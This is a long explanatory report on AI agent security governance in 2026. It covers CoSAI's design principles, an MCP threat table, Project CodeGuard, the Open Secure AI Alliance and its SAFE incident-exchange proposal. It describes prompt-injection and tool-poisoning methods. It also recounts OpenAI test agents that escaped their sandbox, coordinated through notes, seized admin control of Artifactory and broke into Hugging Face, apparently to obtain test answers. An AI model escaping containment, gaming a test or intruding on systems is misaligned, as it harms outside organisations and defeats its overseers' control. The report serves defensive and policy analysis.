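By mid-2025 CoSAI had added a fourth workstream, on secure design for agentic systems. Kalkine Media's *Coalition for Secure AI Welcomes Palo Alto Networks and Snyk* attributes the addition to the security implications of increasingly autonomous AI. The workstream studies how agents change the threats a company faces and develops designs that other developers can reuse. It has attracted the most outside interest of the four, as measured by GitHub stars. CoSAI's front page shows that about 120 users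 had starred its repository by July 2026, nearly twice as many as for any other workstream. Stars are bookmarks, so they are weak evidence of how many people use the advice.

### Three principles for agents

CoSAI's steering committee approved its principles for agent design on 14 July 2025. CoSAI (2025) calls for agentic systems to be "human-governed and accountable", "bounded and resilient", and "transparent and verifiable". The accompanying explanation is more useful to someone building an agent.

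CoSAI (2025) argues against asking a person to approve every action, because approvals slow the agent down and people who see too many requests stop reading them. It recommends that companies instead set firm rules on what the agent may do and require human review only when the risk passes a threshold. An accounts agent, for instance, could pay regular suppliers by itself but stop for review when a supplier's account number changes.

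The second principle limits the damage when something goes wrong. An agent should have access only to the data, tools and computing power that its purpose requires, and its developers should decide in advance how it will fail. It might halt or fall back to a few predictable functions. The accounts agent, for example, could keep sorting invoices while payments were suspended.

The third covers evidence. Developers should be able to verify where a model and its tools came from, and check that the running system is the one they approved. The agent should also produce detailed logs of its inputs, plans, tool use and outputs, so that an investigator could trace a false payment back to the email that caused it.

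CoSAI defines meaningful control as including the ability to predict an AI system's decisions, but it also accepts that people can't always predict the path an agent will take. The principles make more sense if people predict the limits of what the agent can do. For example, if the payment system blocks payments to new accounts, people don't need to know how the accounts agent will interpret a strange email.

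The principles are less ready to apply than CoSAI suggests when it presents them as advice that security teams can use today. A company still has to decide which actions are high-risk, which permissions are strictly necessary and how long to keep the logs, and two companies could decide very differently while both following the principles.

### Securing the connection between agents and tools

The MCP paper is much more specific. Anthropic developed the protocol, which now belongs to the Linux Foundation's Agentic AI Foundation. An application that uses MCP connects to one or more servers that offer tools or data. The accounts agent might use one server for email and another for the bank. When the application connects, each server sends a list of its tools with written descriptions, which the model reads to decide which tool to call.

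CoSAI's *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* (2026) sorts 34 numbered threats into twelve categories. The examples below apply them to the accounts agent.

| Code | Weakness | Example | Main controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-T1 | Poor identity checks | Another program poses as the accounts agent | Verifiable identities, secure delegation |
| MCP-T2 | Poor access control | An agent hired to read invoices can also send money | Minimum permissions |
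| MCP-T3 | Unchecked input | A malicious file name makes a server run a command | Input checks, sandboxes |
| MCP-T4 | No boundary between data and instructions | Hidden text in an invoice orders a payment | Filtering, separate contexts |
| MCP-T5 | Poor data protection | Bank passwords end up in a log | Access control, sandboxes |
| MCP-T6 | No integrity checks | Someone alters the payment tool after its approval | Digital signatures, remote attestation |
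| MCP-T7 | Insecure connections | An attacker intercepts messages to the bank server | Encryption, authentication |
| MCP-T8 | Poor network isolation | A server meant for one laptop accepts outside connections | Network limits, sandboxes |
| MCP-T9 | Misplaced trust | The payment tool relies on the model to spot fraud | Narrow tools, clear requests for approval |
| MCP-T10 | No limits on use | An attacker triggers thousands of expensive model calls | Network controls, payload limits |
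| MCP-T11 | Weak supply chain | An employee installs a fake email server | Approved lists, inventories |
| MCP-T12 | Poor logging | Nobody can tell why the agent paid | Logs of prompts and tool calls |

CoSAI classes 19 of the 34 threats as conventional, eight as known threats that take a different form with MCP, and only seven as specific to the protocol. A competent security team should already know how to handle the conventional threats, such as stolen passwords.

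Tool poisoning is one of the seven. An attacker adds instructions to a tool's description, and the model reads them along with the legitimate text. In a more thorough version, full schema poisoning, the attacker changes the tool's structure. For example, a payment tool might gain a default account number that belongs to the attacker but still look normal to monitoring software. Companies can reduce both risks by using only approved servers and checking digital signatures before they install or update anything.

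The fake invoice falls under another of the seven, resource content poisoning, in which an attacker hides instructions in data that a server retrieves. CoSAI cites a demonstration involving the database company Supabase, in which researchers put instructions in a customer support ticket. An AI coding tool that read the ticket could be made to expose private database tables. The server had given the tool direct access to the database, with far more permissions than it needed.

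Like David C at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, CoSAI accepts that language models cannot reliably separate instructions from data. It recommends filters, but its better advice is to give each tool one narrow purpose and not to let any tool depend on the model for a security check. A bank server could offer a tool that pays approved suppliers but none that sends money to an arbitrary account, so a hidden instruction could not make the model call one.

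Many applications let users switch off the prompt that asks for confirmation before an agent acts. CoSAI recommends that companies lock that setting or have the server request confirmation itself, through an MCP feature called elicitation. CoSAI warns in the same paper that tired users approve such requests without reading them, so the engineer's phone call is best reserved for changes of bank details.

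Some of the controls are precise enough to test. For example, a server should never pass on an access token (a temporary digital key) it receives from a user. It should exchange the token for one with narrower permissions, which limits what a thief could do with it and leaves a record of who authorised the action. Ordinary software containers don't count as a strong sandbox, so servers that run code written by a model need further isolation.

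### Project CodeGuard

CoSAI's members can also donate finished work. In its charter, CoSAI gave Google's Secure AI Framework as an example of a possible contribution. The clearest case so far is Project CodeGuard, which Cisco released as open source in October 2025 and donated in February 2026.

CodeGuard tries to stop coding agents from introducing common weaknesses, such as a password written directly into the code or a form that accepts any input. *Cisco's Donation of Project CodeGuard to CoSAI* (Santos, 2026) describes two ways it does this, called rules and skills. Rules are plain-text instructions that the agent always sees, for example never to put credentials in code. Skills contain more specialised guidance, which the agent loads when it works on something like encryption. CodeGuard translates each rule into the formats that different coding agents use, so a team doesn't have to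 write it several times.

A special interest group within the risk governance workstream now develops CodeGuard, according to OASIS Open's *Cisco Donates Project CodeGuard to Coalition for Secure AI* (2026). The repository is under CoSAI's name on GitHub, and CoSAI recorded updates to it as late as 2 June 2026. In its announcement, Cisco promised that its own security and AI engineers would keep contributing rules, skills and translators.

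Santos argues that the move to CoSAI will keep CodeGuard neutral between coding platforms and build trust in it. He works for Cisco, which donated the project, and also co-chairs CoSAI's board. The transfer gives competitors a formal way to change the rules, which they lacked while Cisco owned the project. Whether they use it will matter more than the change in ownership.

Cisco also reports "great success" with CodeGuard inside the company, but gives no figures for how many vulnerabilities it prevented. CodeGuard's rules are text that a model reads, so they can make insecure code less likely but can't rule it out, and developers still need to test what the agent writes.

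### Do the sponsors set the agenda?

Sponsors formally set CoSAI's agenda, and the first benefit it lists for members is the chance to "guide CoSAI's agenda" from the board. The board creates the workstreams, sets their scope, and chooses the non-sponsors who sit on the steering committee. A university researcher who thought CoSAI was neglecting a danger could raise it at meetings but would have no vote on whether to work on it.

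CoSAI has several rules to prevent any one company from dominating it. Each sponsor has one board vote, and the steering committee must pick its board representative from the non-sponsor seats so that no organisation votes twice. CoSAI also bans sales pitches at its meetings and events.

None of this does much to counter interests that the sponsors share, because that one representative has the only board vote guaranteed to a non-sponsor. CoSAI had more than 40 industry partners in February 2026, and if even half of them hold board seats, non-sponsors have less than one vote in twenty.

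Most of the writers also come from companies. The MCP paper names 28 workstream leads, editors and contributors. Six work for IBM and three for Anthropic, and the three editors work for NVIDIA, Anthropic and Google. Only two of the 28 are listed without an employer or a company email address, though one, Sarah Novotny, is a workstream lead. Big companies can pay their staff to attend weekly meetings, so this pattern might persist even if CoSAI gave outsiders half the votes.

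Company interests may have affected one of the paper's recommendations. CoSAI tells organisations that they "must" run MCP servers and clients in trusted execution environments, areas of a processor that protect programs even from the computer's own administrator. Intel makes such processors, and an Intel employee is one of the four workstream leads. The requirement seems excessive for a small company that runs a simple agent on a laptop, and elsewhere in the paper CoSAI presents the same technology as optional. But CoSAI also names AMD's competing product and acknowledges that the hardware can't fix vulnerable code or stop every physical attack. The contributors may simply have recommended the technology they know best.

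However, CoSAI criticises Anthropic's protocol, MCP, for lacking detailed permission checks and calls its optimistic assumptions about trust a "fundamental architectural flaw", even with three Anthropic employees among the paper's contributors and another co-chairing the steering committee. The involvement of Anthropic's rivals probably made this criticism easier.

An outsider who loses an argument at CoSAI has few options besides publishing her own version. She can point to the public record of the decision. She can also appeal to OASIS if the board arranged a meeting or decision to exclude her, but an appeal wouldn't help if the board let her speak and then voted against her proposal.

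## Why was the Open Secure AI Alliance formed, and who controls it?

The Open Secure AI Alliance grew much faster than CoSAI, to more than 120 members in eight days, but has published much less about how it makes decisions. NVIDIA launched it on 27 July 2026, six days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. The founders used that incident as their main evidence that defenders need AI they can run and modify themselves.

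### The intrusion at Hugging Face

OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could find and exploit security flaws (OpenAI, 2026). It had turned off some of its usual safeguards to see the models' full abilities, and it ran the test in a sandbox with no direct access to the internet. The agents escaped the sandbox, reached the internet and entered Hugging Face's systems, apparently because they had inferred that the company might be storing the answers to the test. GPT-5.6 Sol took part, but a more capable research prototype, which OpenAI never meant to release, carried out most of the attack.

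In the technical report it released on 26 August, OpenAI traced the first warning signs to May, when agents in training began leaving notes for one another on Artifactory, a JFrog program that OpenAI used to supply them with software packages. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about activity that responders linked to an ExploitGym run, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of Artifactory. OpenAI took that copy of the program offline, tightened its controls and resumed cyber tests on 7 July. The next day, agents reached the internet through another flaw in the same program.

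Between 11 and 13 July the agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's production infrastructure, obtained internal credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face detected the intrusion with help from its own AI monitoring and shut the agents out. It told the public on 16 July in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The company could tell that an autonomous agent system had carried out the attack, but not whose system it was. It had found no tampering with the public models and datasets on its site.

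Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI was also unaware of its own part in the breach when it contacted Hugging Face about it on 16 July. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on its own network on 19 July. The next day it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials found in the investigation, and Hugging Face replied that it already had. OpenAI realised only then that both companies were investigating the same event. It disclosed the incident publicly on 21 July.

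Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) adds that two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, released a 91-page analysis the same day as OpenAI's report. OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. The June alert falls outside that period, so the account of why staff let the test continue is OpenAI's own.

### Why commercial models couldn't help

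Hugging Face's log of the attack contained more than 17,000 events. The company's staff needed to establish their order, learn which credentials the attacker had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. They wanted AI agents to read the log and first tried leading commercial models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests. The log was full of real attack commands and malicious code, and the filters couldn't distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone preparing one.

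The engineer who worries about fake invoices could run into the same problem. She would have to paste an invoice's hidden text into her request to ask a model what the text is meant to do.

Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Z.ai, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic absent from Nvidia-led Open Secure AI Alliance*. It ran the model on its own servers and took hours to finish a job that would usually take days. The log and the credentials in it never left Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face advised other defenders to choose and vet a model they can run themselves before an incident. It also wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

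The Alliance's founders saw the attack as evidence that open models matter for security. NVIDIA wrote that Hugging Face had used GLM-5.2 to analyse the attack and "contain the intrusion". The Linux Foundation's *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* (2026) told policymakers that Hugging Face could analyse the attack and fix the problem only because it had access to open models.

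That goes further than what Hugging Face said. The company used GLM-5.2 to reconstruct what had happened. To remove the attacker, it closed the flaw, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced credentials, and it never said that it needed an open-weight model for any of those steps. The model saved days when time mattered, which is a good argument for having one, but that doesn't show that Hugging Face would have been helpless without it.

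OpenAI has offered another remedy by adding Hugging Face to its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, which lets approved defenders use its models for security work, and encouraging others to apply. If the programme works well, fewer investigators will have their requests refused. But a company would need approval before an attack, and it would still have to send its logs to OpenAI, including any passwords in them. An open-weight model avoids both problems, provided the company has the hardware to run it. A reader commenting on Hugging Face's post asked what smaller companies without powerful servers were supposed to do.

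### What else was happening in July

Tom's Hardware presents the Hugging Face incident as the direct cause of the Alliance. The Stack instead links the launch to the release of Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI that nearly matched the best closed models. The Trump administration was reportedly preparing to ban Chinese models on security grounds. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reports that dozens of companies, including NVIDIA, Microsoft and Meta, signed an open letter supporting open-weight models on Friday 24 July. NVIDIA announced the Alliance the following Monday.

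The Alliance had a political purpose from its first day. In the launch statement, NVIDIA asked policymakers to treat open models and security tools as "defensive assets, not liabilities", and warned that blanket restrictions would concentrate power in a few closed providers. It also asked governments and companies to pay for shared datasets, attack simulators and testing tools. *NVIDIA's Open Security AI Alliance Is Missing Some Big Names* (Muncaster, 2026) quotes the security company owner John Strand, who thinks many new AI security initiatives are trying to set industry standards before governments can legislate.

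NVIDIA also has a commercial interest, because companies that run open-weight models on their own servers need chips, which NVIDIA sells. The Linux Foundation came close to acknowledging this when it argued that open models extend competition to chips, applications and services.

### The case for open defences

NVIDIA argues that defenders need both open and closed models so that they can choose the right one for each job. It says open models and harnesses make strong defences available to more organisations, which can inspect these tools, adapt them to their own systems and keep sensitive data in-house. Defenders also avoid depending on a single supplier that might fail or refuse to help during an attack.

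The Linux Foundation bases its argument on the record of open source software, citing estimates that between 76 and 99 percent of commercial codebases contain open source components. It says open source became this widely used because anyone can inspect it and fix its flaws. It also argues that attackers will use advanced AI in any case, so defenders need equally capable models.

The comparison with open source software fits an agent's harness, the software around the model, better than it fits the model. An engineer can read the harness's code to see whether it requires approval before sending money, but she can't read a model's billions of weights to find out whether it will act on a fake invoice. Having the weights does let her test the model as often as she likes, on a version that won't change without notice. Still, the case for openness is strongest for the harness, and both founders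 stress that an agent's security depends on the harness as much as on the model.

The Linux Foundation concedes that open weights carry "real and distinct risks". Once a developer releases a model's weights, it can't control what people do with them, and modified versions are hard to trace.

Gene Moody, field chief technology officer at the software company Action1, thinks this undermines the whole effort. He told Muncaster that thousands of open models already exist, and that many can run on a local machine with no vendor watching. In that setting, he said, the safety controls are "just another layer of software" that someone with enough skill can modify, remove or replace.

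No member of the Alliance appears to have replied to Moody, but NVIDIA had addressed the same point in its launch statement a day earlier. It accepted that people can strip the guardrails from open models, but argued that closed models can also be misused and that keeping weights secret doesn't stop determined attackers. It proposed combining openness with strong safeguards, clear rules against misuse, rigorous testing and quick repairs.

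This is only a partial answer, because a company that hosts a closed model can watch for misuse and cut off a customer, but nobody can do that to a model running on an attacker's own computer. Rules against misuse also do little to deter someone who is already breaking the law.

Moody's objection, however, is about attackers who run their own models, while much of the Alliance's planned work is about protecting a company's own agents. A stranger who emails a fake invoice can't retrain the accounts department's model or delete the rule that new payees need approval, whether or not the model's weights are public. Public weights do let him download the same model and practise on it until he finds wording that works, but a payment system that rejects unapproved accounts would still stop him. The Alliance's plans include this kind of enforcement, and Moody's argument is a reason to put more effort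 there and less into the model's good behaviour.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, raised a wider doubt in a company post responding to the open letter of 24 July. He didn't mention the Alliance. He agreed that open weights widen access to AI, strengthen competition in at least some uses and give customers more control, and he said Anthropic had never advocated a ban. But he rejected the letter's claim that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and thought the opposite at least as likely.

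Amodei's main example was biology, where a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while developing a defence would take years. The example applies less well to computer security, where a defender can sometimes fix a flaw within hours of finding it. He wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, and would use the results to judge how dangerous open models are.

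The Hugging Face incident gives some support to each side. An open-weight model helped the defenders, and the attackers were models whose weights were never public. But those models attacked while their developer had safeguards switched off, and anyone with a copy of an open-weight model can try to remove its safeguards too. One case can't show whether attackers or defenders gain more from open models overall. The main advocates also have a commercial interest in the answer, since Anthropic sells access to closed models and NVIDIA sells the hardware for open ones.

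### Who joined and who stayed out

The Linux Foundation's launch announcement lists 37 members, including NVIDIA and the foundation itself. Press reports gave figures from "over 30" to "nearly 40". The original members included Microsoft, IBM, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks, Hugging Face and SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok models. They also included companies that mainly use AI rather than sell it, such as Capital One, DoorDash and Siemens.

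On 4 August, NVIDIA reported in *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency* that the alliance had more than 120 member organisations. Amazon and Visa were among the newest. GitHub, Intel, Mistral, Mozilla, Okta, Samsung and Uber are also on NVIDIA's later list but not on the original one.

That later list had 122 names in late October, so the Alliance more than tripled in its first eight days and then hardly grew, unless NVIDIA stopped updating the page after handing over the project. NVIDIA calls all 122 "inaugural partners", even those that joined after the launch, and doesn't say what a partner has to do. Many have offered code, often tools they had already built, but being listed is weak evidence that a company has committed staff or money.

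JFrog is a member, so the alliance includes both the company whose software the agents exploited and the company they broke into. The company that was running the agents is not a member.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta were not on the October list, and there is no sign that any of them had joined by December 2026. Google has an indirect connection through Wiz, a cloud security company that it agreed to buy in 2025 and that is now a member.

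| Company | Member of the Alliance | Signed the open-weight letter | Member of CoSAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No | No | Yes |
| Google | No | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | No | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | No | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| NVIDIA | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Only Anthropic's absence has a reported explanation. According to The Stack's *Anthropic insists it's not pushing open weight AI ban, but*, Amodei said the company wasn't joining because he was concerned about abuse of open-weight models. His post describes that concern in response to the open letter, so the link to the Alliance depends on The Stack's reporting.

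That explanation doesn't fit the other three well, because they signed the letter. Muncaster found no clear reason for the absence of Google and OpenAI. They may have disliked joining a project founded by a supplier, or a campaign that used OpenAI's accident as its main example, but neither company has said so. All four belong to CoSAI, so they don't object in general to working with competitors on security.

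Their absence matters because they run some of the most capable agents and see failures that nobody else does. OpenAI, for example, had the records of what its agents did before they reached Hugging Face. Kevin Kirkwood, head of information security at the security company Exabeam, told Muncaster that the major frontier developers "need to be at the table". He also wanted the industry to agree on who is liable when an agent exceeds its instructions, which better tools wouldn't settle.

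### From NVIDIA to the Linux Foundation

In their launch announcements, NVIDIA and the Linux Foundation described the Alliance's goals and tools at length, but neither mentioned a charter, board, workstreams or schedule, or explained who would approve the Alliance's work.

A new project can reasonably start before all its rules are ready. CoSAI, for example, formed its technical steering committee about three months after its launch. The Alliance quickly formed one working group to draft the proposal for SAFE, its incident exchange, and the Linux Foundation published that proposal on 4 August. The Linux Foundation also praised NVIDIA for contributing working code to the Alliance, "and not just thoughts about the need for safety".

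Still, NVIDIA had founded the Alliance, announced it and kept the member list, so other companies, including some of its competitors, had reason to wonder whether they were joining a shared project or an NVIDIA campaign.

On 2 September the Linux Foundation announced that it was taking over the Alliance. The foundation was an obvious host because it had been a member since the launch, and NVIDIA had said that the Alliance would build on two of the foundation's existing efforts, the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) and Akrites. The foundation had set up Akrites in June to protect critical open source software (Linux Foundation, 2026). Virtualization & Cloud Review reports that the new governance model was intended to help vendors work together. The Linux Foundation (2026) repeated the news in a press release on 14 September.

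As a result of the move, the Open Secure AI Alliance's website now carries the foundation's copyright notice and links to its trademark policy, and organisations that want to join go through the foundation's enrolment system. The Alliance invites companies, researchers and governments to contribute tools or research, work on shared standards and "help shape guidance for policymakers and regulators".

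A neutral host can stop one company from treating a project as its property, but it doesn't automatically give the members equal power. CoSAI also has a non-profit host, and its published rules and prices show that the sponsors control its board. The Alliance's website showed no charter, governing board, steering committee, membership fees or voting rules in early September, and the Alliance doesn't appear to have published any of them by December 2026.

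The foundation may explain some of the terms to organisations that apply. Others cannot tell whether NVIDIA kept a reserved seat or a veto, whether larger members pay more and get more votes, or whether someone without an employer in the Alliance could approve a change. The engineer can read the SAFE proposal and comment on it today, but if she suggests a change, she cannot look up who will decide on it or who would hear an appeal.

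The Linux Foundation also hosts OpenSSF, which publishes an overview of its structure, so hosting doesn't explain why the Alliance hasn't published one. Until it does, its claim to neutral governance depends mostly on the Linux Foundation's reputation. That may be enough for a company that wants to donate a scanning tool it has already released, but a company deciding whether to share confidential details of its own security failures will probably want to know who is in charge.

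## What would the Alliance's incident exchange require, and would companies take part?

Under the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), companies would report in confidence when an AI agent breaks into someone else's system, and sometimes when one nearly does. The exchange would then look for recurring failures and publish advice on preventing them. NVIDIA announced the draft on 4 August 2026. Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents had broken into three weeks earlier, helped write it.

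SAFE is still a proposal. The Open Secure AI Alliance's website listed it as the current request for comments in early September, and there is no sign that the Alliance had revised or adopted it by December.

Neither the Alliance nor the Linux Foundation appears to have announced which outside suggestions it accepted. An outsider who gets no answer can't tell whether her suggestion was rejected or not read.

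### What members would have to report

Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) lists the groups the drafters want to take part: AI developers, companies that deploy models, cloud and tool providers, independent researchers, critical infrastructure operators and others. Government agencies could join only as "non-controlling observers". The engineer's small firm could presumably join if it used an agent, even if it had never trained a model.

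Members would agree to report an incident if an AI system:

- accessed or exploited another organisation's system without authorisation
- breached confidential information
- kept probing a live system after its operator suspected that the activity was unauthorised

They would also report certain near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not.

Under the draft, "intent does not determine whether an event is reportable". A member would have to report a break-in even if someone had mistaken a real system for a simulation. This matters most for security tests, where a company may believe that its sandbox is sealed and a model may treat a real target as part of the exercise. The target's owner suffers the same harm either way. The rule also avoids delay, since investigators may need weeks to work out what an agent was trying to do.

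The fake invoice might not be reportable, because none of the three conditions clearly applies. The accounts agent pays the attacker from a bank account it has permission to use. It doesn't enter anyone else's system, and it doesn't have to reveal anything confidential. The company could treat the payment as a near miss, but that would be odd once the money has gone.

Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, help explain this gap by distinguishing security, which protects an AI system from outsiders, from safety, which protects outsiders from the AI system. By that definition, the fake invoice is a security incident, while the intrusion at Hugging Face is mainly a safety incident because an AI system harmed an outside company. SAFE's conditions mostly describe agents that harm outsiders, although the Alliance presents it as a security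 project.

Wei and Heim studied how nine US industries report incidents: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They focused on safety incidents and rights violations, and warned that security incidents may need different procedures. Much of what SAFE would collect is about safety in their sense, so their evidence is more relevant to SAFE than that warning suggests.

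That evidence supports collecting reports of near misses. In one hospital study they cite, 82% of reported incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm. By another estimate, near misses are up to 300 times as common as harmful events. A system that records only harmful events therefore provides far fewer cases to learn from.

SAFE needs a precise definition of a near miss. An accounts department might receive hundreds of fake invoices a year, most of which its payment system blocks. If members reported every one, the exchange would have little time for anything else. If each member decided for itself which were worth reporting, some would probably report almost none.

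Companies have exploited unclear rules before. Wei and Heim describe a case in which a US regulator failed to specify which documents about defects carmakers had to hand over. The carmakers gave confusing answers and denied that the defects affected safety, and one later recalled vehicles for the problems it had denied. Some US states exempted encrypted data from their rules on reporting breaches, and companies did not report breaches even when thieves had also stolen the encryption key. Consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed this loophole.

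### What the records would show

After an incident, members would have to preserve the agent's prompts, tool calls and traces (step-by-step records of what it did), along with records of the identities, permissions and credentials it used. TinyFish's *flight recorders without immunity* adds human interventions to this list.

In the fake invoice case, the prompts would contain the hidden instruction, and the tool calls would show when the agent changed the account number and sent the money. The permissions would show why it could pay a new account. A record of human interventions would show whether a manager approved the payment, and perhaps what the agent told the manager.

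The harness can miss some of an agent's actions, although Justin Boitano, an NVIDIA vice president, told Axios that it is the agent's "flight recorder" because it can see everything the agent does. If an agent starts a program that then acts by itself, the harness may record the command that started the program but little of what the program does next. An agent that gains control of the computer where the company stores its logs might also be able to change them, so the company should keep a copy where the agent can't access it.

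Two companies may also each hold half the evidence, as Hugging Face and OpenAI did. An exchange that received both sets of records could put together a fuller account than either company alone.

The Linux Foundation says SAFE's reviews would cover the whole system around an agent and names seven areas. The table applies them to the Hugging Face case, using what OpenAI has disclosed.

| Area | What a review would examine |
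|---|---|
| Models | The agents apparently inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to their test |
| Safeguards | OpenAI had turned off some of the models' usual safeguards |
| Tools | Agents used Artifactory, a program that supplied them with software packages, to leave notes for one another |
| Runtime environment | The sandbox failed to keep the agents off the internet |
| Monitoring | A tool raised an alert on 27 June, two weeks before the intrusion |
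| Human operations | Staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the activity |
| Supply chain | Artifactory, which JFrog makes, had flaws that the agents exploited |

Human operations and the supply chain were important in this case, though the Alliance's website doesn't list them among the seven layers of an agent. A review of only the model and its sandbox would have missed the decision to let the activity continue.

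A review's value would also depend on how far back it could go. The outside analysis that OpenAI requested started too late to cover the June alert. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September 2026, finds that limited, voluntary investigations like this one produced useful lessons but left important questions open because of their narrow scope. SAFE could ask for earlier records, but the proposal's announcement doesn't mention any power to make a company hand them over.

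Other companies would get advice from the exchange that they can use and check. The Linux Foundation suggests that SAFE could publish reusable tests, detection rules, model configurations, guidance on responding to incidents, and policies that software can read. After the Hugging Face case, for example, the exchange might publish a rule that detects agents leaving messages in a package store. A company could install that rule without knowing whose agents had first left such messages.

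### Five deadlines

Cybersecurity Dive and Axios together describe five deadlines. The dates below show when each would fall in the Hugging Face case if counted from 21 July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed its part in the incident.

| Deadline | What the member must do | Date in this case |
|---|---|---|
| As soon as possible | Notify the affected organisation | 21 July |
| 72 hours | Notify customers after a credible exposure of their data | 24 July |
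| Four business days | Send SAFE a confidential report | 27 July |
| 30 days | Publish a preliminary factual report, when appropriate | 20 August |
| 90 days | Provide an update on repairs | 19 October |

Because 25 and 26 July fall on a weekend, the confidential report moves to Monday 27 July. Asking for a short report first and the details later is sensible because it warns people early and leaves the company time to investigate. Wei and Heim suggest a similar approach for serious AI incidents.

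OpenAI published its technical report on 26 August, six days after the 30-day deadline. But its 21 July statement might have counted as a preliminary report, which would have met the deadline a month early. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the draft also makes the 30-day report "subject to security, legal and investigative constraints". A company's lawyers could nearly always find a legal reason to wait, so this deadline may be the easiest to miss without breaking the rules.

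The starting date matters more than the length of any deadline. Counting from 19 July, when OpenAI detected suspicious activity on its own network, would bring the confidential report forward to 23 July. The bigger problem is that there had been warning signs for weeks. On 5 July, OpenAI responders found that agents had gained administrator control of Artifactory. If that had counted as a near miss, a confidential report would have been due on 9 July, two days before the agents began breaking into Hugging Face.

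Even then, a report might not have prevented the intrusion, because the agents had already reached the internet on 8 July and the exchange would have needed time to study it. An immediate warning to JFrog could have been more useful, since the agents got out through another flaw in JFrog's program. It isn't clear whether SAFE would treat the maker of a flawed program as an affected organisation.

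Delay was a much bigger problem in another case. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the government wasn't told until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

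If OpenAI had recognised the breach in June and followed SAFE's timetable, it would have warned the Australian government straight away. Its 90-day update on repairs would have been due between 30 August and 28 September, depending on the date of the breach. The government instead learned that something had gone wrong at roughly the time that update would have been due. But if OpenAI didn't notice the breach until later, the deadlines would have been later too, because a reporting timetable doesn't help a company discover what its agents have done.

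The law doesn't fill this gap reliably. According to Wei and Heim, as of November 2025 only China, the European Union, California and South Korea had adopted rules that specifically require reports of incidents involving general-purpose AI. GovAI reports that Californian officials judged the Hugging Face intrusion to fall below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI did notify the EU authorities, but EU rules don't require an independent investigation or make developers routinely share lessons with one another.

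SAFE would cover some of what GovAI wants governments to require, including reports of near misses, preservation of specified data, and follow-up on repairs. It would also add to the reporting that companies already do. Wei and Heim count 22 US federal agencies with at least 45 requirements for reporting cyber incidents, and some of these requirements are duplicates. A company that has just had a break-in may be reluctant to file another report with a four-day deadline, unless it can send the same report to several places.

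### The aviation model

The Alliance's model is the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs for people who work in American aviation. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, trace its origins to the crash of TWA Flight 514 in 1974. The plane descended too low while approaching Dulles Airport and hit Mount Weather in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Almost six weeks earlier, a United Airlines flight had survived a similar incident. The two events persuaded people that aviation needed a way to collect such warnings before a crash.

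NASA's system started in 1976 (1975 by Wei and Heim's account) and has since received more than two million reports. Wei and Heim attribute much of its success to the separation between NASA and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates the airlines. The FAA had NASA run the system because NASA can't punish the people who report to it. With certain exceptions, the FAA can't use the reports to penalise anyone either. The FAA also involved the industry early in the design.

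NASA removes identities before it enters a report in the database, and TinyFish says nobody's identity has ever leaked. SAFE would also publish findings without identities, but it has no independent organisation to hold the original reports. The Linux Foundation says the proposal recommends independent governance so that no single vendor controls the findings. The foundation could hold the reports itself, since it hosts the Alliance, but many of the companies that would file them are Alliance members, so the foundation would need rules on which of those companies could read them.

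Wei and Heim compare reporting systems on seven dimensions, which the table uses to set SAFE beside NASA's system.

| Dimension | SAFE, as proposed | NASA's system |
|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning | Learning |
| Who reports, and to whom | Companies and researchers, to the exchange | Pilots and other aviation workers, to NASA |
| Type of incident | Security incidents, many of which are also safety incidents | Safety incidents |
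| How close it came to harm | Actual breaches and some near misses | Mainly hazards and near misses |
| Enforcement | Joining is voluntary, but members must report | Voluntary |
| Anonymity | Confidential reports, published findings without identities | NASA removes identities before storing reports |
| What happens next | Analysis, recommendations, public reports and updates on repairs | Analysis and warnings about hazards |

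The two systems have the same goal but differ on almost everything else. A pilot who tells NASA that she nearly landed on the wrong runway doesn't have to publish an account of it, whereas SAFE would ask companies for a confidential report and, in many cases, a public one within 30 days. Public reports help hold companies responsible, which is a reasonable aim, but people speak more freely when they don't expect punishment. Wei and Heim found that few systems combine accountability with learning because the two aims tend to need opposite rules.

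Boitano's comparison also mixes up two parts of aviation safety. NASA's system relies on people's own accounts of what went wrong. Flight recorders are mainly for accident investigations, which a separate agency, the National Transportation Safety Board, conducts in the United States. The board has no power to regulate airlines and lets outside experts take part in its investigations. An exchange that collected technical evidence of actual break-ins would do both NASA's job and much of the investigators' job, and it would have to deal with victims who might want compensation.

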